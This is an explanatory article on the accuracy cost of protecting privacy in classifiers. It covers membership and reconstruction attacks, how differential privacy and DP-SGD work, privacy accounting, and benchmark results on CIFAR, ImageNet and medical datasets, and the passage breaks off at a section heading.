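# What privacy protection costs a classifier in accuracy: differential privacy and input restriction compared

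## What can a classifier reveal about a person, and to whom?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam, or chest X-rays into pneumonia or no pneumonia. Developers train a modern classifier by running a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers fit a set of examples with known answers. People then use the classifier on new cases. When the examples and new cases describe people, both training and use can expose private information, and the usual remedies tend to make the classifier less accurate.

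Two of those remedies are differential privacy and input restriction. Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change the probability of any output of a procedure. In training, it usually means adding random noise. Input restriction means withholding, coarsening or obscuring part of the classifier's input. Both are called privacy protections, but they protect different people from different parties, so a comparison of how much they reduce accuracy has to start with who could learn what.

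Suppose a hospital wants to predict which of its patients will develop a certain disease. It has records of past patients from paper forms, online surveys and medical devices, but not the computers to train a model. So it sends the records to a cloud company, which trains the classifier and runs it. When a new patient comes in, the hospital sends that patient's data to the company and gets a risk score back. This example comes from *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a kind of survey known as a "systematization of knowledge". It covers data minimisation, the legal principle that an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose.

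This arrangement can leak information in two ways. The past patients' records leave traces in the finished model, and someone with access to the model may be able to recover part of them (the model leak). The hospital and the cloud company have the new patient's data directly, as does anyone who breaks into either (the input leak).

### The model leak

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. This works because models often make slightly more confident predictions on records they were trained on than on others. The attacker submits a record, notes the model's confidence, and compares it with the confidence expected from similar models trained with and without that record.

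Whether revealing that someone was in a training set harms them depends on who else was in it. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, give the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether a cancer immunotherapy will work. Everyone in its training data had cancer, so anyone who learns that a person was in the data also learns their diagnosis. With a model trained on the general population, the same discovery may be harmless.

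Attribute inference tries to discover a hidden trait of a person. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) describes the most obvious way to do this against a model, which is to run a series of membership tests with a different guess at the trait each time. For example, an attacker could test whether the training data included the person's record with cancer listed, then with AIDS listed. This attack can work only as well as the membership test it uses.

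Reconstruction tries to recover whole training records. *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes membership inference as a decision problem and reconstruction as a search problem, because in reconstruction the attacker starts with the model and no record to check. Many reconstruction attacks begin with an arbitrary image and adjust it until the model assigns it confidently to a chosen class. A common objection is that this yields only a typical example of the class. A typical example can still reveal what someone looks like if each class is one person's face, but for a class such as "pneumonia" it shows only a generic pair of lungs.

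Some attacks recover actual training images under narrow conditions. *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) demonstrates this on classifiers trained on ten images each, but the rate of false reconstructions rises as the training set grows. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) proves that, for another such attack and under certain assumptions, infinitely many alternative training sets fit the same model, some arbitrarily far from the true one. An attacker with no prior knowledge of the data therefore cannot tell which is right. For classifiers of realistic size, then, membership inference is the attack with the most evidence behind it.

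Researchers mostly score membership attacks by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is also used to score diagnostic models. It is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model gives two sick patients risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The sick patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Random guessing gives 50%. For a membership attack, the positive cases are the records that were in the training data.

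Knolle and colleagues ran such attacks on diagnostic models for seven medical datasets, including X-rays, mammograms, electrocardiograms and emergency-department records. Averaged over all records, the attacks did little better than guessing. But the researchers also trained 200 models per dataset, each on a random half of the patients, which let them score the attack for each patient separately. In every dataset, a small group of patients was highly exposed. Bigger models made this worse. On a set of skin photographs, no patient had an attack AUROC of 95% or more with a small network, but about one in ten did with a large pretrained one.

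A model that leaks more is not necessarily better at its task, though. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained two classifiers on top of the same pretrained image model, using CheXpert, a collection of about 224,000 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. A membership attack had an AUROC of 69% against the simpler classifier and 91% against the more flexible one, yet the simpler one was, if anything, slightly better at diagnosis (77.2% against 76.6%). On a second X-ray collection, the flexible classifier again leaked more and was only half a point better at diagnosis. Using a simpler classifier can evidently prevent some of the model leak with little or no loss in diagnostic performance, without any formal privacy method.

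There is also a sceptical camp. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, went through 13 influential attacks and asked whether each one works reliably, at reasonable cost, on a model that is competitive and has not simply memorised its examples. None met all of these conditions at once. Part of the trouble is base rates. If *p* is the share of candidates who really are members, TPR the share of members an attack catches, and FPR the share of non-members it wrongly flags, then the share of its accusations that are correct is

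$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \times \text{TPR}}{p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}}$$

One attack in the review identifies 99% of the training set's members and wrongly flags about 3% of non-members. If half the candidates are members, 97% of the people it flags are members, but this falls to 78% if only one candidate in ten is. According to the review, people also have plausible deniability, because a training set rarely covers a whole population and an apparent match may be somebody else with the same known details.

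The deniability argument is strong against an attacker who knows a person's age and postcode, but much weaker against one who has the person's X-ray. Knolle and colleagues tested a case in between, using only basic clinical information from an emergency record, such as age, sex, chief complaints and vital signs, and some patients still had high attack scores. They had also taken steps against memorisation, and their models performed within a few points of published ones. They also attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models, using one ready-made comparison model and no special hardware, and reached AUROCs of 61% and 65%. Those scores are too low to show reliably that a particular person was in the training data, and part of them may reflect the hospital, because members and non-members came from different hospitals. The two groups are partly talking about different patients, since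 a typical patient seems to face little risk from the model leak but an unusual one can face a lot.

### The input leak

Anyone who receives a patient's submission can read it without an attack. It is harder to tell how much the submission contains, because it often includes information that neither the patient nor the doctor can see. Chest X-rays are the standard example. Askari and Golnari note that computer representations of them encode sex, age and self-reported race, although clinicians cannot read race from the image. A hospital that deletes the "race" field from the form but still sends the X-ray has therefore not withheld the patient's race.

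The same thing happens with ordinary tables of data, where one column can serve as a proxy for another. Staab and colleagues therefore describe counting the sensitive fields someone can access as a naïve measure of risk. A better measure is whether an attacker can infer the missing values from what is left, link the reduced record to another dataset, or single out one individual. Inferring the missing values is attribute inference again, but aimed at a submitted record instead of a model.

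The input leak also affects more people over time, because everyone who asks for a risk score submits an input, while the group of past patients is fixed once training ends. The hospital may also keep those inputs to train a later version of the model, which would expose the new patients to both leaks.

### Six points of attack

Staab and colleagues identify six points during training and use where an adversary could get at the data. The adversary may be an outsider who breaks in or one of the parties. In the paper's labels, T stands for training and I for inference, which means running a finished model.

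| Point of attack | What the adversary gets in the hospital example | What can guard it |
|---|---|---|
| T-Collect | Past patients' records as they hand them over | Noise that patients' own devices add first |
| T-Preprocess | The same records after the hospital has cleaned them, before training | The same noise; removing fields before upload |
| A-Store | Copies that the hospital keeps | The same noise; removing fields before storage |
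| A-Model | The finished model | DP during training; the same noise; removing fields, for those fields only |
| I-Collect | A new patient's data at the moment of submission | Never asking for a field; noise on the patient's device |
| I-Preprocess | The new patient's data on its way to the cloud | Removing or coarsening fields before sending |

The usual form of DP, called central DP, appears in only one row. The hospital and the cloud company handle every record in readable form, and noise is added only during training. This protects past patients from anyone who later obtains the model. It does not hide them from the hospital, the cloud company or a thief who copies the stored files, and it does nothing for a new patient who submits data to get a risk score. Staab and colleagues give the general rule that a defence built for a late point assumes trust in every earlier party, while one built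 for an early point often covers later points too.

A model trained with differential privacy needs more data to reach a given accuracy, so a hospital that adopts it has a reason to collect more records, and each extra record is exposed at all the earlier points.

Local differential privacy adds noise to each person's data before anyone else receives it, so the protection doesn't depend on the hospital or the cloud company being honest. It covers all four training-side rows in the table, and a version exists for new inputs. It typically greatly reduces performance.

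The protection that input restriction gives depends on who removes the information and when. If the hospital collects a patient's income and deletes it before the upload, the hospital sees it but the cloud company doesn't. If the hospital leaves income off the form, no one receives it. The remaining fields are still sent in full detail unless someone makes them less precise, for instance by replacing a birth date with an age band.

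Two other techniques often come up in the same conversation. In federated learning, the data stays where it is and only updates to the model travel. Knolle and colleagues point out that this gives no protection against their attacks, which target the finished model. Homomorphic encryption lets a company compute on data it cannot read. In the ideal case it yields exactly the model one would have had anyway, so it costs no accuracy and does nothing about the model leak. (It does cost a great deal of computation, and training under it still works only for simple models.)

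DP's formal guarantee concerns whether a person's record was in the training data. Staab and colleagues warn that this does not translate into protection against someone who tries to infer a patient's attributes from other data. A method with no formal guarantee may protect better against that kind of inference.

### The cost compared with what?

The simplest measure of a classifier is accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. Accuracy works well enough on the two photograph collections that DP researchers use most: CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of everyday objects and animals in ten classes, and ImageNet, a much larger set usually divided into a thousand classes. On medical data it can mislead. If five patients in a hundred have a disease, a program that always answers "healthy" is 95% accurate, but its AUROC is 50% because it ranks sick patients above healthy ones no better than chance.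 Studies on CheXpert therefore usually report AUROC, as do many on EyePACS, a set of about 89,000 retinal photographs graded from 0 to 4 for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. AUROC and accuracy measure different things, so a point of one is not equivalent to a point of the other.

The choice of baseline can also change the measured loss from DP several times over. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2025) took an image model pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on EyePACS with DP, at a privacy budget of ε = 8 (smaller values of ε are stricter, and 8 is at the loose end of the usual range). DP lowered the model's AUROC by 2.8 points, from 83.6% to 80.8%. But the best unprotected result they list for EyePACS is 95.1%, which is 14.3 points above the DP result. On CheXpert, the model reached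 82.6% with DP and 87.6% without it, while the best unprotected result was 93.7%, so the loss is either 5 points or 11.

Both comparisons are legitimate. The gap between a protected classifier and the same classifier without protection isolates the effect of the noise. This gap, in percentage points, is the accuracy loss in the strict sense. For input restriction, the equivalent comparison is with the same kind of classifier given the full input. The gap to the best available model is closer to what a hospital would want to know, because DP can rule out some of the techniques used in a top system. Batch normalisation, for example, is a common training aid that mixes information across a batch of images. The standard DP training method cannot use it, because the mixing leaves no fixed bound on the influence of a single image. The larger gap is also less reliable, because the 95.1% comes from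 a separate study whose set-up may differ. Some of those 14 points may therefore have nothing to do with privacy.

The strict measure can also mislead, because a mediocre model may lose almost no accuracy when privacy protection is added. Mokhtari and colleagues also tested a large pretrained model on CheXpert, with its main body frozen so that only a small network on top learned from the X-rays. It scored 82.27% at ε = 8 and 82.28% without privacy protection, but was still more than 11 points behind the best unprotected model.

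## How does differential privacy work, and why does it lower accuracy?

Differential privacy is a property of a training procedure, not of the resulting model. Suppose the hospital trained its classifier twice, once with a certain patient's record and once without it. Ordinary training would give two slightly different models, and an attacker who had all the other records might be able to tell which one was trained on the patient's record. A differentially private procedure adds enough randomness that either dataset could plausibly have produced either model.

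Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the idea in 2006 for statistical databases. In the version now usual in machine learning, a procedure *A* satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and for every set *S* of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

For a classifier, the output *A*(*D*) is the full list of trained weights, which are the numbers inside the program. *S* can be any collection of outputs, such as "all models that give this patient a risk above 90%". The probabilities come only from the random choices during training. When δ is 0, the two probabilities must be equal at ε = 0, so the model cannot depend on the data. One probability can be up to 2.7 times the other at ε = 1, and up to 2,981 times at ε = 8. The limit works in both directions because *D* and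 *D′* can swap places.

The δ is a small extra allowance, needed because the usual training method adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) points out that such noise cannot meet the definition with δ = 0 for any ε, because far out in the tails of two slightly shifted bell curves, the ratio between their heights grows without limit. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide from Google, recommends a δ far below 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of records. In the worst case that the definition permits, each record has a probability δ of being completely exposed, so 100,000 records with δ = 1/100,000 would mean one exposed person on average. With Gaussian noise, the guarantee instead weakens gradually in the tails.

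The strength of the guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If it is a single X-ray, a patient with many X-rays gets much less protection than the stated ε suggests. In an example from Ponomareva and colleagues, a guarantee of ε = 2 per training example becomes ε = 40 for someone who contributed 20 examples. Some researchers also let *D* and *D′* differ by swapping one record for another, instead of adding or removing one, which makes the same ε roughly twice as strong.

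### What ε means for an attacker

Take the membership inference attack again, and give the attacker every advantage: all the other training records, and the target's own record as well. The only open question is whether the target was in the data. By Bayes' rule, seeing the model multiplies the attacker's odds by the ratio of the two probabilities in the definition. If δ is ignored, that ratio is at most e^ε. Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, turn this into a ceiling on the attacker's certainty, given a starting belief *p* that the target is in the data:

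$$\text{certainty} \le \frac{p}{p + (1-p)e^{-\varepsilon}}$$

For an attacker who starts from even odds, this is e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

| ε | Odds multiply by at most | Ceiling, starting from 50% | Ceiling, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 55 | 98% | 36% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |

Kazan and colleagues warn that (ε, δ)-DP is weaker than the δ = 0 guarantee holding with probability 1 − δ, which is how people often describe it. In their example, a manager who is 50% sure that a particular employee gave a bad review sees noisy totals from a staff survey. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the manager's belief always stays between about 48% and 52%. With δ at one in ten million, they can guarantee that range with a probability of at least 99%, rather than the 99.99999% that the common description implies.

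ε = 8 gives more protection than the table suggests, because the table gives a ceiling that an attacker on a real training run would reach only for very rare outputs. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, calculated the best possible attack on one run with a budget of about ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The run came from De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), whose *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* is a standard reference for DP on images. An attacker who wrongly flags 10% of non-members could catch at most 61% of members, whereas the limit calculated from ε and δ alone is 99.95%. If one candidate in ten is a member, the precision formula from the previous section implies that at most about 40% of that attacker's accusations would be right.

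The same budget numbers can also mislead when people compare two models. Kulynych notes in *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!*, a blog post on this work, that Gaussian noise with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ is less private than Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹. Researchers usually choose δ based on dataset size, so the same ε may not mean the same protection on a small dataset as on a large one. Gomez and colleagues propose using a single number, μ, instead. An attack is then at least as hard as telling which of two bell curves a single draw came from, when both curves have standard deviation 1 and their centres are μ apart. For the run above, μ is 1.57.

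Differential privacy limits only what a person's own record adds to what others can learn about them. No value of ε stops people from learning general facts. If a study finds that smoking causes lung cancer, people will revise their guess about a particular smoker's health, whether or not that smoker took part.

### One step of private training

Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step the program takes a batch of examples and measures how wrong the model is on them. It then computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives the direction in which the error increases fastest and how steep that increase is. It moves the weights a little in the opposite direction and repeats.

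The obvious way to make this private would be to train normally and add noise to the finished weights. The noise would have to cover the largest change that one record could cause, and for a neural network nobody has a useful limit on that. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, therefore limited each record's influence at every step instead. Their version of an earlier method, DP-SGD, is now the usual one. One step goes like this:

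1. Draw a batch at random, including each of the *N* training examples with probability *q* = *B*/*N*, where *B* is the intended batch size.
2. Compute a separate gradient *g*ᵢ for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient: if its length is more than a fixed maximum *C*, shrink it to length *C* and keep its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ*C* to every number in the sum, where σ is the noise multiplier.
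6. Divide by *B* and update the weights.

As a formula, with *w* for the weights, η for the step size and ξ for a list of random draws from a standard bell curve,

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \left( \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i} g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \frac{\sigma C}{B}\,\xi \right)$$

For example, a model might have two weights, a clipping length of 1 and a batch of two examples. The first example's gradient, (3, 4), has length 5, so clipping divides it by 5 to give (0.6, 0.8). The second example's gradient, (0.3, 0.4), has length 0.5, so clipping does not change it. The clipped gradients sum to (0.9, 1.2). Adding or removing any one example can change that sum by a length of at most 1, and noise in proportion to that length can mask the change. The gradients have to be clipped before they are averaged. Ordinary training sometimes clips too, but usually after averaging,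 which would still let one extreme example dominate the batch.

Now let σ = 1. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 1 for each weight, whatever the batch size. With a batch of 2, the average gradient is (0.45, 0.6) and the noise in it has a standard deviation of 0.5 per weight, so a single step could easily go the wrong way. With a batch of 4,096, that standard deviation falls to about 0.00024, but a real network has many weights, and noise is added to the gradient for every one. With a million weights, the noise has a total length of about 0.24, while clipping limits the average gradient to a length of 1.

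The larger batch also uses more of the privacy budget per step. Random sampling protects privacy because an attacker cannot be sure that a given record was used in a given step, and a larger batch makes each record more likely to be used. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a batch of 2 includes a given image about once in 25,000 steps, while a batch of 4,096 includes it about once in 12. To stay within the same total budget, the larger batch needs a bigger σ or fewer steps.

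Large batches help because they give a better estimate of the gradient over the whole dataset. In *Subsampling is not Magic*, Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024) prove that this is the only benefit left as the number of steps grows, because the required σ becomes proportional to the batch size and the noise in the average stays the same. With fewer steps, they find that a larger batch also reduces the noise in the average. In the experiments of De and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, accuracy kept rising as the batch grew from 256 to 16,384. Larger batches take more computing time, because each step processes more images.

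### How the budget adds up

A training run has thousands of steps, and each one reveals a little about the data. The simplest way to calculate the total privacy loss is to add up the ε and δ of every step. At ε = 0.01 per step, 10,000 steps would come to ε = 100, which is useless as a guarantee. But this sum assumes that every step leaks as much as it can, always in the attacker's favour. The noise actually makes some steps look as if the target was in the data and others as if they were not, and these partly cancel. Advanced composition, a standard result, uses this to lower the total for the same 10,000 steps to about ε = 5.8, but adds 10⁻⁵ to δ.

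A privacy accountant is a program that keeps this tally. The one that Abadi and colleagues built, the moments accountant, gets a much lower total by using the exact shape of the noise and the random sampling. It works with the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of an output with the target's record and without it. For each step, the accountant bounds the quantity

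$$\alpha(\lambda) = \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda \times \text{privacy loss}}\right]$$

for a range of positive numbers λ. These quantities describe how often large losses occur, and they can simply be added across steps. At the end, the accountant converts the total back into a budget with

$$\delta = \min_{\lambda} \exp\left(\alpha_{\text{total}}(\lambda) - \lambda\varepsilon\right)$$

For a run that samples 1% of the data at each step, with σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, 10,000 steps come to ε = 1.26 by this method and 9.34 by advanced composition. The training and the model are the same in both cases, and only the proof is better. After 40,000 steps the moments accountant gives 2.55, so four times as many steps roughly doubled ε. This fits the general pattern in their main theorem, which holds for moderate budgets:

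$$\varepsilon \approx \text{constant} \times \frac{q\sqrt{T \log(1/\delta)}}{\sigma}$$

where *T* is the number of steps. The formula also shows why more data helps. With twice as many records, the same batch is half as large a share of the data, so *q* halves and the developer can afford less noise. Newer accountants calculate the budget numerically, and Gomez and colleagues consider them accurate enough to treat as exact.

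In practice, developers mostly fix ε and δ first, pick a batch size and a σ, and then use the privacy accountant to calculate how many training steps they can run. Strictly speaking, trial runs on the same records to find good settings use up privacy budget too, but De and colleagues, for example, leave that out of their figures.

The privacy loss stops growing once training ends. Any calculation on the output of a differentially private procedure keeps the same guarantee, as long as it does not use the private records again, a property called post-processing. The hospital can query the finished model any number of times, publish its weights or compress it to fit on a phone, and the past patients' ε stays the same. The usual proof for DP-SGD even assumes that the attacker sees every intermediate version of the model, so a developer can average several of those versions without increasing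 ε. Retraining on the same records does increase the total ε, because it uses the private data again.

### Where the accuracy goes

Clipping biases the average gradient because it shrinks long gradients and leaves short ones unchanged. Suppose a batch has four examples, one with the gradient (4, 0) and three with the gradient (−1, 0). The true average is (0.25, 0). Clipping to length 1 shrinks the first gradient to (1, 0), so the average becomes (−0.5, 0) and the model moves in the opposite direction. Averaging over more batches does not remove this bias.

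Unlike the distortion from clipping, the noise is random and partly averages out over many steps, but it makes each step less reliable. A larger *C* distorts fewer gradients but requires more noise, because the noise is proportional to *C*. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting *C* to the median length of the unclipped gradients. Later researchers found that many small values of *C* work almost equally well if the step size is adjusted to match. De and colleagues think this suggests that the noise harms accuracy more than the clipping does.

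DP also limits the number of training steps. In ordinary training, more steps almost always improve the fit to the training data, but under DP, taking more steps on the same privacy budget requires more noise in each. For one network on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8 and a batch of 4,096, De and colleagues found the best compromise at a noise level σ of about 3, which allowed about 2,500 steps. Less noise allowed too few steps, and with more noise, the extra steps did not make up for the noise added.

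Together these limits keep the model from fully learning even its own training examples. The best set-up in one series of tests by De and colleagues, again at ε = 8, correctly classified 81.5% of the training images and 79.7% of the images held back for checking. The small gap helps privacy, because models that do much better on their training data are easier targets for membership inference. But without DP, the same kind of network scores above 95% on new images.

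Some of the accuracy loss occurs because developers can't use certain tools, or can't use them in the normal way. DP-SGD rules out batch normalisation, and removing it left the network in these tests at 50.8% accuracy. Replacing it with group normalisation, which works within a single image, raised accuracy to 66.3%. Data augmentation, training on randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image, usually improves accuracy but lowered it here. De and colleagues instead averaged the gradients of 16 copies of each image before clipping, which raised accuracy from 71.2% to 78.4%. Each image still contributes only one clipped gradient, so the copies use no extra privacy budget.

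Together, the changes raised the network's accuracy from 50.8% to 79.7% with ε and δ held fixed. Much of the original loss therefore came from using ordinary training methods in a setting they do not suit, rather than from the guarantee itself. However, finding better methods takes a lot of computing. Computing a separate gradient for every example made each update about nine times slower for one large network, so a developer with limited hardware may have to settle for a smaller model or less careful tuning.

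### Other ways to protect the training data

The best-known alternative for neural networks is PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), from *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016). The developer splits the private records into separate groups and trains an ordinary "teacher" model on each. The teachers then vote on a label for each example in a public, unlabelled dataset. The developer adds noise to the vote counts, gives each example the label with the highest noisy count, and trains a "student" model on these labelled examples. The developer releases only the student. Each patient's record is in one group, so it can change at most one teacher's vote on each example.

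Suppose there are 250 teachers, and the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 20. If 180 teachers vote for pneumonia and 70 against, the noise will almost never change the outcome. If the vote is 130 to 120, the noise will change the outcome about 36% of the time. PATE therefore works best when the teachers agree. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) replaced the original Laplace noise with Gaussian noise, which has lighter tails, and introduced a version that releases a label only if the teachers agree strongly enough. Every vote uses some of the privacy budget, so the student gets a limited number of labels. The student's own predictions are post-processing and use no more of it.

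PATE also works with models that do not learn by gradients, and its original version did better than the first DP-SGD results on two sets of digit images, with a stricter ε. But it needs public data that resembles the private data, which a hospital may not have. Splitting the private data also leaves each teacher with few records to learn from, only 200 each when 50,000 records are divided among 250 teachers. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) warns that if outsiders train some of the teachers, a corrupt teacher can make attacks much more powerful.

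Other methods keep the gradients but change the noise. DP-FTRL adds noise that is correlated from step to step, so that later noise cancels part of the earlier noise. It does not depend on random sampling, which is hard to arrange when the data sits on many people's phones. Ponomareva and colleagues cite results in which a version of DP-FTRL beats DP-SGD at small ε, often by a lot.

Simpler models allow more direct methods. Logistic regression, for example, has a convex error function, which roughly means a single valley with no false bottoms. With some further assumptions, we can calculate how far one record can move the lowest point. Output perturbation uses that limit to set how much noise to add to the finished weights, the approach that fails for neural networks. Objective perturbation adds a random term to the error function before training, which can require less noise. Both can reach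 ε = 1 or below with only a slight loss of accuracy. However, the standard proofs assume that training reaches the lowest point, and Ponomareva and colleagues report that well-tuned noisy gradient descent has produced better models even on small convex problems.

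## How much accuracy does differential privacy cost on standard benchmarks?

Differential privacy lowers accuracy on the standard photograph collections by anywhere from about half a percentage point to more than forty points. The loss depends mostly on public pretraining, which means first training the model without privacy protection on images that the developer treats as not needing any. The developer then fine-tunes the model by continuing its training on the private images with differential privacy. A model trained from scratch skips pretraining and starts from random weights.

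De and colleagues set the reference results for both cases in 2022. Besides CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of tiny pictures instead of CIFAR-10's ten, and Places-365, which has 1.8 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene. For some of the pretraining they used two internal Google collections, JFT-300M and JFT-4B, which have 300 million and 4 billion labelled images. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

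| Private dataset | Pretraining | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | Without DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 56.8 | 65.9 | 73.5 | 81.4 | Over 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 94.7 | 95.4 | 96.1 | 96.7 | 99.5 (best published) |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | 70.3 | 74.7 | 79.2 | 81.8 | 96.1 (best published) |
| ImageNet | None | – | – | – | 32.4 | About 76 |
| ImageNet | JFT-4B | 84.4 | 85.6 | 86.0 | 86.7 | 88.5 |
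| Places-365 | JFT-300M | – | – | – | 55.1 | 57.0 |

The 88.5% and 57.0% come from the same pretrained networks fine-tuned without DP, so those rows show the accuracy lost to DP itself. "Over 95" and "about 76" are what the same kinds of network usually reach in ordinary training. *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists the two best published results. These come from different networks, so they probably overstate the accuracy lost to DP.

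Training from scratch with differential privacy lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 14 points at ε = 8 and 38 points at ε = 1, and on ImageNet by about 44 points even at ε = 8. With pretraining on JFT-4B, the drop on ImageNet shrinks to 1.8 points at ε = 8 and 4.1 at ε = 1. At a much stricter ε = 0.1, De and colleagues' model still classified 77.6% of the images correctly, slightly more than an ordinary ResNet-50, a common network for this task, trained without privacy.

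### What large batches and other techniques contribute

Group normalisation and averaging over several copies of each image, described in the previous section, account for most of the improvement that De and colleagues made on CIFAR-10. Increasing the batch from 256 images to 4,096 added another 3.7 points, and weight standardisation, which keeps the weights in each filter on a common scale, added 1.2. Parameter averaging, in which the developer releases a running average of the weights from many steps instead of the weights from the last one, added a further 1.3. The noise differs from step to step, so part of it cancels in the average. De and colleagues reached their final accuracy of 81.4% by increasing the batch size to 16,384 and the number of copies of each image to 32.

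Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor (2026), in *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale*, measured how batch size affects the noise relative to the gradient during the first pass through CIFAR-10 at ε = 4. The noise was about 17 times as long as the average gradient with a batch of 256, but shorter than the gradient with a batch of 4,096, even though the larger batch required a noise multiplier σ almost three times as high.

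The same measurements help to explain why harder tasks lose more. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10, so the noise was the same, but the gradient was much weaker. Even at a batch size of 4,096, the noise was still five times as long as the gradient. Tang, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes*, suggest that harder tasks also lose more because, with many classes, the noise is more likely to push an image into a neighbouring class. When they trained on CIFAR-100 from scratch with the methods of De and colleagues, they got 44.2% accuracy at ε = 8, compared with 66.7% with clipping but no noise.

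Tang and colleagues give a similar no-noise figure for CIFAR-10. A smaller network used by De and colleagues reaches over 94% accuracy in ordinary training, 88.9% with clipping but no noise, and 79.5% at ε = 8. So clipping and the other changes to training seem to lower accuracy by about five points, and the noise by about nine more.

Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022), in *TAN Without a Burn*, worked out how to choose the batch size and noise without endless trial runs. ("TAN" stands for "total amount of noise".) They found that once σ is above about 2, the budget depends almost entirely on one number, *s*, which compares what a single record contributes over the whole run with the noise added over the whole run:

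$$s^2 = \frac{q^2 T}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad \varepsilon \approx s^2 + 2s\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$$

As before, *q* is the share of the data in each batch and *T* is the number of steps. Their best ImageNet run had batches of 32,768 out of about 1.28 million images, 18,000 steps and σ = 2.5. These values make *s* ≈ 0.97, and with δ = 8 × 10⁻⁷ the formula gives ε ≈ 8.2, close to the 8 that a proper privacy accountant calculates. Below σ = 2 the formula is no longer accurate and the real ε rises sharply. This is the other reason to use large batches. With a small batch, a developer who wants little noise in the average gradient has to set σ so low that the privacy guarantee becomes very weak.

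The formula also gave Sander and colleagues a way to search for good settings with little computation. If the batch and σ are both divided by 128, each step has the same noise in its average gradient, and the model learns in nearly the same way. The small run has no meaningful privacy guarantee, but it shows which settings work. Such a search took less than a day on one graphics processor, while each full-size run took four days on 32. One full-size run with the best settings then reached 39.2% on ImageNet at ε = 8, up from 32.4%. They also confirmed that adding data helps most, as doubling the dataset halved ε and improved accuracy.

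### Why pretraining helps so much

Pretraining helps private models far more than ordinary ones. Tang and colleagues pretrained a network on abstract textures produced by an untrained image generator. The textures contain no photographs, so this stage uses no one's data. Starting from this network instead of random weights raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.7 points when they trained without noise, and by 12.5 points at the noise level for ε = 1.

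With a suitably small step size, the two private runs improved at about the same pace, so most of the final difference between them was there at the start. An ordinary run can spend many steps learning to detect edges, shapes and textures before it learns to tell a cat from a dog, but in a private run every step uses up some of the privacy budget. Pretraining teaches the model these general features in advance, without using any of that budget.

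A pretrained network also lets the developer reduce the total noise by training fewer weights. The developer can freeze everything except the last layer, which picks a class based on the features the network detects. With a network pretrained on ImageNet, De and colleagues got 70.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100 at ε = 1 by training only the last layer, and 67.4% by training the whole network. At ε = 8, training the whole network did better, with 81.8% compared to 77.6% for the last layer, because the larger privacy budget was enough to adapt the features to the new images.

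Tang and colleagues combined the two by using a small part of the privacy budget to train the last layer and the rest to train the whole network. This reached 72.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1. Skipping the first stage lowered accuracy to 69.0%. Training only the last layer works well at very strict budgets. It reached 57.1% at ε = 0.1, about what De and colleagues got at ε = 1 by training from scratch. But it can't exceed 74% even without noise, because features learned from abstract textures have limited use for photographs.

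### The record since 2022

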